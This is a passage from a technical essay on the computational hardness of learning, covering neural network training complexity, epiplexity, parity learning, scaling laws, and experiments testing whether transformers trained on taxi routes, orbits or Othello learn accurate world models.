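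Such a proof would be a reduction that translates each 3-SAT formula into a learning problem, as in the attempted proof about human behaviour. The reduction has to generate labelled examples (x, y), so it contains a fast program that turns coin flips into examples. Suppose one-way functions don't exist. Then, given a new x, one can work backwards to coin flips that make the program produce x, run the program on them, and read off the label y. If x determines y, this label is correct. Anyone with the reduction can therefore solve the learning problem, and so decide typical 3-SAT instances, without a learner.

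A proof of this kind would therefore also show that one-way functions exist if typical NP problems are hard. That would rule out Pessiland, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. Applebaum and colleagues show that a proof using simpler reductions, which ask the learner only whether a dataset is learnable at all, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of ever larger classes of problems above NP. Its collapse is even less likely, and most theorists believe it doesn't happen.

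Their results cover reductions that consult the learner in a fixed number of rounds. They do not rule out a reduction that keeps adapting its questions to the learner's answers, or a different kind of proof. Still, theorists haven't proved that prediction is NP-hard when the model can take any form, even for arbitrary worlds, let alone for the human world.

### The structure a limited observer can extract

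Kolmogorov complexity treats the output of a pseudorandom generator as simple, although no feasible observer can use that simplicity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the observer's computing power. Among the models that run within a chosen time limit, let M be the one that minimises the total description length L(M) + L(x | M) of the data x. The epiplexity of x is L(M), the length of that model. The remainder, L(x | M), is what still looks random to an observer with this time limit. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes epiplexity as the amount of structure that the best model can extract within that limit.

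The two quantities separate kinds of data that a single number would confuse. For an observer with a reasonable time limit, they come out roughly as follows:

| A million symbols of | Epiplexity | What still looks like chance |
|---|---|---|
| the letter a | tiny | almost nothing |
| coin flips | tiny | a million bits |
| pseudorandom bits | tiny | a million bits |
| English prose | large | much, though far less than for random letters |

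With unlimited time, the pseudorandom bits would move close to the first row, because the observer could find the key.

The measure also helps explain some puzzling facts about machine learning, such as why learners get much better at chess from games that a short program plays against itself. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in the classical theory a computation can't add information to its input, so the games contain little more information than the program and its random choices. But a limited observer can't work out good moves from the rules alone, so the games contain structure that is new to it.

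The order of the data can matter for a similar reason. If a text gives two large primes and then their product, the product is easy to predict, but predicting the primes from the product is infeasible, even though both orders contain the same information. Finzi and colleagues report that with some orderings a model learns more structure and does better on new kinds of tasks, even though its predictions during training are worse.

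Nobody can measure epiplexity exactly for complicated data, because this would require finding the best fast model. Researchers can only estimate it from the models they manage to train, so it is better suited to comparing datasets than to showing how far a trained model falls short of the best one.

### How much of the human world looks encrypted?

People encrypt private messages, passwords and bank transfers. Outsiders cannot feasibly predict the encrypted data, and a world model can do no better than treat it as random. This rarely prevents the model from predicting people. Knowing that two colleagues exchange messages every morning is useful even without knowing which bytes they send. The content matters when it later affects what somebody does, as with a secret order to sell a company, but an outsider without the key is no worse off than if the order had been given in a closed room.

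Nobody encrypts prices in financial markets, but competition removes patterns from them. When traders find a regularity they can profit from, their trades tend to erase it, and what remains looks random to anyone with similar methods. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that prices may come from a partly deterministic mechanism, which investors must try to discover with limited computing power. It also notes that the structure to be learned from a market simulator can shrink to almost nothing once the learner has the simulator's code. Prices may look random to today's traders, but there is no proof that they would look random to every feasible algorithm, which is a much stronger property.

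Most other human behaviour has to be predictable to people. Drivers anticipate other drivers, for example, so driving can't look random to an observer with a human brain. Cryptographers have to design their functions carefully, and attackers have still broken many that looked secure. It would be surprising if ordinary social life produced equally secure functions by accident.

Human decisions do share one feature with encryption, in that the intermediate steps that would make learning easier are often hidden. Much of what leads to a decision happens in people's heads or in unrecorded meetings. But people also explain themselves, write drafts and keep minutes. A learner can also ask them questions, and this kind of access makes automata easy to learn.

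Compression gives some idea of how much structure practical methods can find. The program nncp compresses English Wikipedia to 0.86 bits per byte, while an encrypted copy would need all eight. No feasible test can determine how much of the remaining 0.86 bits is chance and how much is structure that no fast method can find, because pseudorandom data pass every such test. Some of it may be structure that a better program would find, just as most of what gzip leaves uncompressed turned out to be predictable.

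## Training a neural network

Neural networks are the best predictors of text, and training one means searching for the numbers inside it. Finding the best numbers is NP-hard even for tiny networks, but developers routinely train networks with billions of numbers.

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A threshold unit outputs +1 if the total is above zero and −1 otherwise. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden neurons.

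The input to the training problem is the shape of the network, a list of n data points x with their labels y, a way of scoring errors, and a target γ. The question is whether some weights and biases w satisfy

loss(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f_w(xₙ), yₙ) ≤ γ,

where f_w(x) is the network's output for x. The sum on the left is the training error. It covers only the data on the list, so a network can have a training error of zero and still be useless on new data.

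### Three threshold units

Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that this problem is NP-complete for a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. Stephen Judd had already proved NP-completeness for larger and more irregular networks, even when the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right.

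The proof starts from a puzzle that amounts to seating guests at two tables. The host has a list of groups, and no group may sit entirely at one table. Deciding whether such a seating exists is NP-complete. Suppose the guests are Ana, Ben and Carla, and the groups are Ana with Ben, and Ben with Carla. Blum and Rivest give the network one input per guest and these six examples:

| Ana, Ben, Carla | Label | Meaning |
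|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | + | nobody |
| 1, 0, 0 | − | Ana alone |
| 0, 1, 0 | − | Ben alone |
| 0, 0, 1 | − | Carla alone |
| 1, 1, 0 | + | first group |
| 0, 1, 1 | + | second group |

We assume for now that the network outputs + only when both hidden units do. A good seating then gives weights that fit the examples. For example, if Ana and Carla sit at table 1 and Ben at table 2, the first hidden unit gives Ana and Carla a weight of −1 each and Ben a weight of 3. It outputs + if the total is above −1/2, so it outputs − for Ana alone and Carla alone, and + for every other example. The second unit follows the same rule for table 2, so it outputs − only for Ben alone.

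Weights that fit the examples also give a good seating. For each guest, at least one hidden unit must reject that guest's own example, and that unit determines the guest's table. Suppose the first unit rejects both Ana alone and Ben alone. Since it accepts the empty input, Ana's and Ben's weights must each pull the total below the threshold. Together they lower it at least as far, so the unit also rejects the first group, even though that group is labeled +. So no group can sit entirely at one table. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, prevent the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way. A fast training method would therefore solve the seating puzzle quickly.

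Blum and Rivest also found that the same data can be easy to fit with a different network. If the output unit outputs + when the hidden units have opposite signs, and inputs may take three values, training is still NP-complete. But the hidden units have opposite signs exactly when the product of their totals is negative, and this product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold unit that receives the inputs and these products can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. As with automata and short programs, the problem is hard because the answer must be compact. With 100 inputs, the single unit needs about 5,000 weights, while the original network needs about 200.

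### The existential theory of the reals

Most modern networks have smoother units than these, so the exact sizes of the weights matter. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and its neurons have no biases and pass on their totals unchanged. The network multiplies the input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so fitting the example "1 gives 2" requires uv = 2. More neurons and examples add polynomial equations, which must all hold at once.

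Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training can encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Even modest systems can be very hard to solve. Abrahamsen and colleagues give the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square box. This is easy to write as a list of inequalities, but the box's side is known only to be between about 3.788 and 3.878.

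Their proof uses neurons that pass on their totals unchanged, connected in a specially chosen pattern. If every neuron were connected to every neuron in the next layer, training such a network would be easy, because it would reduce to a standard form of linear regression. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, showed that the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs. They also proved that some datasets of whole numbers can only be fitted exactly with irrational weights, such as ones involving √2. With a single output, the problem is in NP. With some other activation functions, it may be harder than ∃ℝ-complete, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that it might not even be decidable.

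Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why developers train networks by gradual adjustment instead of using the excellent solvers for NP-complete problems. This is doubtful because computers store each weight in a limited number of bits. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) repeated the analysis with weights of limited length and found that training a ReLU network is then only NP-complete. However, they proved that training deep networks whose neurons square their totals is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one. Repeated squaring can double the number of digits at every layer. The proof relies on an unusual way of scoring errors, but a weaker result holds for a standard scoring method.

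### Data with only two dimensions

*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training is NP-hard even if each data point consists of only two numbers. Each data point can be pictured as a location on a map, with its label as the height there. The output of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs then forms a surface of flat and tilted pieces, which has to pass through the given heights. Four ReLUs can form a levee, a long ridge with a flat top. Froese and Hertrich place the points so that each levee can run in only one of a few directions, and these directions encode the choices in a variant of 3-SAT.

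Their result holds even when the target error is zero, which also rules out approximation within any factor. An algorithm that always came within a factor of a million of the smallest error would have to reach zero whenever zero was possible, so it would solve the NP-hard problem.

If the number k of hidden neurons is also fixed, an algorithm by Raman Arora and colleagues finds the best weights in about 2ᵏ × n^(dk) steps, apart from polynomial factors, where d is the number of inputs. For a thousand points in two dimensions and four neurons, that is 1.6 × 10²⁵ steps, or half a year on the exascale machine. A fifth neuron increases the time to a million years. Froese and Hertrich also derive limits on how much such running times can improve, but these limits assume the exponential time hypothesis, which is probably false.

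It is unknown whether every network of fixed size can be trained optimally in polynomial time. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, found a polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks of fixed size in which every hidden neuron passes its output to only one other neuron. They also showed how to turn any other network of fixed size into a larger one that the algorithm can train and that can fit the data at least as well. One way to do this is to replace a neuron that feeds three others with three copies that feed one each, and let the copies' weights differ.

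*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding a suitable network of this kind with the fewest hidden neurons is NP-hard, even when the input is a single number.

### How developers avoid the hard cases

Developers rarely need the smallest network, and with enough neurons a perfect fit is easy. Suppose a network has to output 5, 3 and 8 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. One can choose its ReLUs one at a time:

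1. The first starts at 0 and rises by 5 per unit. The output at 1 is 5, as required.
2. The output at 2 would now be 10 instead of 3, so the second ReLU starts at 1 and falls by 7 per unit.
3. The output at 3 would now be 1 instead of 8, so the third starts at 2 and rises by 7 per unit.

Each new ReLU corrects one point without disturbing the earlier ones. If each data point consists of several numbers, a weighted sum first combines them into one number that differs for every point. With n points of d numbers each, the construction needs only 2n + d weights and biases, and it works for any labels. The hardness proofs therefore apply only to networks with fewer neurons than data points.

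This doesn't fully explain the success of language models, which are usually trained on many more tokens than they have weights. These models can't memorise everything, and their training error stays well above zero. But their developers don't need the lowest possible error. They stop training when the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't always make a problem easy. Judd's result applies even when the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right, and Froese and Hertrich cite hardness results for some versions of training that allow a small additional error. These results, too, are about the worst possible data. Collections of photographs or conversations presumably don't encode seating puzzles, but nobody has proved that training on them is easy.

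### Guarantees for very wide networks

Developers train networks by gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In principle, the search could get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises the error even though very different weights would make it much lower.

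*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that this doesn't happen if the network is wide enough. Let n be the number of data points, L the number of layers and δ the smallest distance between two data points. If the number of neurons in every hidden layer is at least a certain polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, gradient descent from random starting weights almost certainly brings the training error as close to zero as desired in a polynomial number of steps. For classification, the trained network gets every training example right.

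In such a wide network, each weight needs to change only slightly, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output. Within that small range, the network acts almost like a linear model, and its error is shaped almost like a bowl, so going downhill leads to the bottom. Theorists describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel. This does not conflict with NP-hardness, because the network is far larger than the data require.

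Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are "quite large" and might not apply to practical networks. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) also points out that networks of ordinary width often move far from their starting weights and learn new features of the data, which the neural tangent kernel doesn't capture.

Theorems that allow such movement guarantee less. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the error is zero. Such a point may be the best solution, a worse local minimum, or a level spot on a slope. The paper also shows that exact stationary points are optimal outside a special set of bad cases, but it doesn't show that gradient descent always reaches an optimal one. According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow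 models* (2026), a general theory of finite-width networks that makes no special assumptions "remains elusive".

### Fitting the data without learning anything

Even the strongest of these guarantees concerns only the training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that success on the training data can mean little. They trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows the results of training without any of the usual techniques against overfitting.

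| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, a convolutional network | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, an older convolutional network | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With random labels, there is nothing to learn about new photographs, so the networks classified them no better than by guessing among ten classes. They still fitted the training data almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, the larger photo collection in Guerzhoy's counterexample, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

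The theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues covers both kinds of labels because it only requires the data points to differ from each other, so it can't explain why the networks trained on true labels recognise new photographs. Any explanation has to use some property of the labels or their relation to the data.

The networks in this experiment fitted random labels, which a network that can represent only simple rules would fail to do. This contradicts what had been the natural explanation for why networks generalise, that they can't represent very complicated rules. Techniques against overfitting don't explain it either. Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without them, and adding randomly cropped copies of the photographs and penalising large weights raised this to 89.05%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats why networks generalise as a puzzle to be solved.

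Part of the answer must be inductive bias. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent finds some of them much more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues explain that for linear models, gradient descent converges to a solution with small weights. Nobody has yet derived a general guarantee about natural data from such a bias in deep networks.

### Parities, which gradient descent learns slowly

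The same preference can make a simple rule very hard to find. One example is the problem of learning a sparse parity. A hall has n switches and a lamp that depends on only k of them. The lamp is on when an odd number of these k switches are up. A learner sees the state of the lamp for many random settings of all the switches, and has to predict it for new settings.

Very few observations are enough to determine which switches matter. If 3 of 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 30 observations almost certainly leave only the right one. Gaussian elimination can find the relevant switches in polynomial time, even when many switches matter.

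The problem is harder for gradient descent because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. If a learner has found two of the three relevant switches, the lamp is still on half the time for every setting of those two, so the average error barely indicates which switch to try next. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over the examples provably need a number of steps that grows roughly as n to the power k.

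In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent comes close to this limit. They trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on rules with up to 30 inputs, of which up to 4 mattered. All of them could learn the rule within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. The exponent increased at larger n. Even if the exponent were exactly k, learning a rule with 10 relevant inputs out of 1,000 would take 10³⁰ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take more than 30,000 years.

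In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped to zero. Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent gradually strengthens the relevant inputs from the start, long before this affects the error. If the network were instead guessing at random, some runs would succeed almost immediately, and in a million runs none did.

These limits show only that each method fails on some parities, so a particular parity might still be easy to learn. If the lamp depends on every switch, there is only one possible rule, so there is no need to search for the relevant switches, and a small network can represent the rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a standard form of gradient descent still fails on it. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, random starting weights, a simple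 linear loss and a little random noise at each step. The slope of the error is so small almost everywhere that the noise overwhelms it, and the weights drift randomly. The number of steps needed for any real improvement grows exponentially with the number of relevant inputs.

One fixed rule can't be hard for every method, just as a single dataset can't. Shoshani and Shamir mention that gradient descent can carry out Gaussian elimination on a contrived network with suitable starting weights. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture, proved only under specific assumptions, that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need at least about n^(k−1) steps to learn a parity.

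If all the recorded lamp states are correct, the difficulty is a weakness of gradient descent, and Gaussian elimination avoids it. If some are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too, and theorists believe that every method needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Several encryption schemes rely on this.

Parities are hard to learn because each fact is useless until the learner has all the others. Human behaviour probably contains few rules like this, because single facts usually carry some information. For example, a shop is more likely to be open on a weekday, whatever the weather, and a learner can start from that and refine it. Even a parity would be much easier to learn if the data showed the running result after each relevant switch. The learner could then find the switches one at a time, and the exponent would no longer grow with k.

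### Scaling laws are measurements

Since no theorem says how well a large language model will predict new text, developers rely on measurements. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. In its basic form,

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss on new text, C is the amount of computation, data or model size, and L∞, A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The loss falls towards a floor L∞ as C grows. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude in language and vision.

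Returns diminish quickly when α is small. With α = 0.05, ten times as much computation removes only 11% of the excess loss above the floor, and halving the excess takes about a million times as much. Developers can still use the law to predict roughly, from small training runs, the loss of a much larger one.

Such a prediction is an extrapolation, and nothing guarantees that the curve will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law "a local empirical model" because the slope can differ between ranges and experimental conditions. The law also describes an average over all text, so it doesn't limit the error on any particular input, and a low average doesn't show whether the model has learned how the world behind the text works. Extrapolation can fail for parities, for example, because the error barely moves until shortly before the network succeeds.

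Theorists disagree about where the exponents come from. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for growing amounts of data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of small language models on two datasets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general mechanisms fix the exponents, and that changes in the data or the network affect only the other constants. The paper describes this hypothesis as not yet fully verified. A confirmed theory of either kind would make extrapolation safer, but it would describe what a training method achieves, not the best that any method could achieve.

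Researchers estimate the floor L∞ from particular kinds of networks and training methods, and a better method might have a lower floor. L∞ may therefore include more than the part of human writing that nobody could predict. For pseudorandom data, the fitted floor would be eight bits per byte, even though a very short program can generate the data.

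## Testing whether a trained network has learned the world behind its data

A network trained without guarantees may predict new data well and still have a poor model of what produced the data. To find out how often this happens, researchers train networks on data from fully known worlds, such as a street map or a simulated solar system, and compare what the networks have learned with those worlds.

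### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gives a starting point and a destination, then a list of directions such as north, east or southwest. The training data did not include a map of the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

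The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of generated routes: the shortest possible routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All the networks did very well on ordinary tests. Their most likely next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

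But a high share of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A network that was right about every possible next move after every possible sequence would have recovered the rules exactly, but near-perfect accuracy guarantees far less.

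### Two tests from automaton theory

The street map can be treated as a finite automaton whose state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two states of the smallest automaton differ exactly when some continuation is allowed from one of them but not from the other. That continuation may be many turns long, so checking only the next turn can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests:

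- Compression. Two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The network passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- Distinction. Two routes lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that really separate the states that also separate them according to the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that really do so.

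A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's turns a probability above 1%. A perfect model would score 100% in every column of this table.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest after random changes | about 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
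| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route left no alternative. The map for the random-walk network contained impossible streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east and others that would need flyovers. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the error rate alone doesn't explain why the network's map was so inaccurate.

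They then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Probability of a forced turn | Shortest paths | Shortest after random changes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
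| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest-path routes in the training data average just under 40 turns. If 1% of turns are forced, about two thirds of such rides contain no forced turn. The success rate was also about two thirds, so a single forced turn was probably enough to ruin most of the rides that had one. This makes sense because the shortest-path routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Random walks contain plenty of bad turns, and the network trained on them handled forced turns much better.

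### An accurate map that the network can't always use

Behaviour alone can't show what is inside a network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce during a ride, and found a good map. Each intersection has its own pattern of activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90% of the time on new rides.

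The network also uses the patterns. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of the scenes, the network's next turn was the one that led to the destination from the new position. With patterns for random intersections, this happened in only 8%.

They trace the errors to the network losing track of the taxi's position. Thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a small space, and the correct one becomes fainter on unfamiliar routes. The pattern for another intersection may then be the strongest, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. This happens most often when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides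 in the map-drawing test. Strengthening the correct pattern throughout each ride raised success with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9% and the compression score from 52% to 69%.

A tangled map reconstructed from a network's outputs is therefore weak evidence that the map inside it is tangled. But this reasoning applies only to the random-walk network. In the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position to the same standard for only 13% and 17% of intersections, and those networks failed on almost all rides with forced detours. Even the random-walk network has only part of a world model if it can't reliably use its accurate map to plan a route.

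### Planets without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

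The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. Even when it predicted new orbits 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A network that has learned to use this state should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on it. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions for new orbits. The predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits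 in nearly the same state.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches the network's predictions. The search found a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. In one law, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true states instead of the orbits, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

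That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. Heavy and light planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun, so a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit. The researchers gave the simple method the masses, but gave the network only a couple of known forces from each system. The test on our solar system doesn't have this problem, because they scaled each planet's forces so that its mass cancelled out. They also repeated the larger experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again got a nonsensical law.

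Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks and data. Their experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what such shortcuts can look like. They further trained networks that had been trained to predict the next move, this time to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. Information about which moves are legal is enough to predict the next move, so the original training did not reward getting the rest of the board right.

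### Kepler's model predicts better than Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific reason for the failure with orbits. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and even 20 billion tokens of data taught it this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could hardly work out distances, let alone forces.

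Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead, and added a little noise to its inputs during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. This improved its predictions. What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force was harder to read off. With only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

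The Kepler-like network also made more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who picked the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues suspect the Newton-like network would do better in situations unlike the training data, but they haven't tested this.

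Neither the taxi nor the orbit experiment is evidence that learning a world model is computationally intractable. A ride with a single turn reveals one street, so a simple program could reconstruct the map from enough short rides. Newton's law is a short formula, and a standard search finds it once the right quantities are available. Changing the training can also help a lot. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers trained on the same taxi rides produced a more consistent map and handled detours better when they were also trained to predict their own next internal state. The failures come from gaps in the data and unsuitable inductive biases, and the data and biases can both be improved without solving an NP-hard problem.

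### When success requires a world model

Driving to one destination is a narrow task, and an agent that can pursue many different goals may not get by on shortcuts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it can't, under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
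- The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time.
- The agent can be given any goal that consists of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible one.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in one state leads to another state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

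|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often a ferry crosses on time. We ask the agent to take the ferry 100 times and achieve either at most 60 on-time crossings or more than 60, and to show by its first action which it has chosen. A capable agent picks the more likely outcome. If we repeat this with other thresholds, its choice will switch near the typical number of on-time crossings, which gives us an estimate of P.

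For P = 1/2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the formula gives an error of at most 7.5 percentage points. Goals with about 100 times as many steps would reduce this to 0.75 points. The formula is less informative about rare events. With the same δ and n, the error limit for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is almost 5 in 1,000, so the agent needn't have learned anything useful about that event. And if an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, it can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

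The taxi networks are consistent with this theorem because they don't meet its conditions. A forced detour amounts to a multi-step goal of making certain turns and then reaching the destination, and the networks trained on shortest paths nearly always fail at it.

The main objection is that real agents don't meet the conditions either. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that their abilities are patchy, and that one badly learned transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if it doesn't matter for most tasks. Richens and colleagues partly address this with an experiment in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the model extracted from them was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the rate expected from the theorem. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

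The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, which no person or machine does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that have incomplete information or choose partly at random, but the model extracted from a randomised agent is less accurate. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, and the agent may not use it for planning.

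Richens and colleagues conclude that training such a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. A proof that the human world is intractable to model would therefore also be an argument that such agents can't feasibly be trained in it. But the theorem doesn't prove that the human world is intractable to model. Its conditions are also so demanding that people don't meet them, so an AI system could match human performance without the kind of world model the theorem requires.

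### Tests of recent language models

The networks in the taxi and orbit experiments were trained on only one kind of data, while large language models are trained on a very wide range of text. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were poor, but the test was small, with only five solar systems.

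Newer language models are better at writing world models that work than at writing correct ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models wrote world models that a computer could run. For open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed the basic checks in all 27 attempts, while the other three models each passed in 16 or 17. Claude's world models included about 72% of the structure in the reference versions, but only about 45% of their own structure matched the reference. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since there can be several reasonable ways to formalise a situation.

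Tracking a changing world is harder. In *World Agent* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to keep a simulated world running and carry the consequences of events forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey from June 2026, cites a test involving physical surroundings in which leading models predicted the results of several consecutive actions at close to chance, while people remained highly accurate. These scores could soon be out of date, and a low score doesn't show whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or, like the taxi network, fails to use it.

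### What low prediction error certifies

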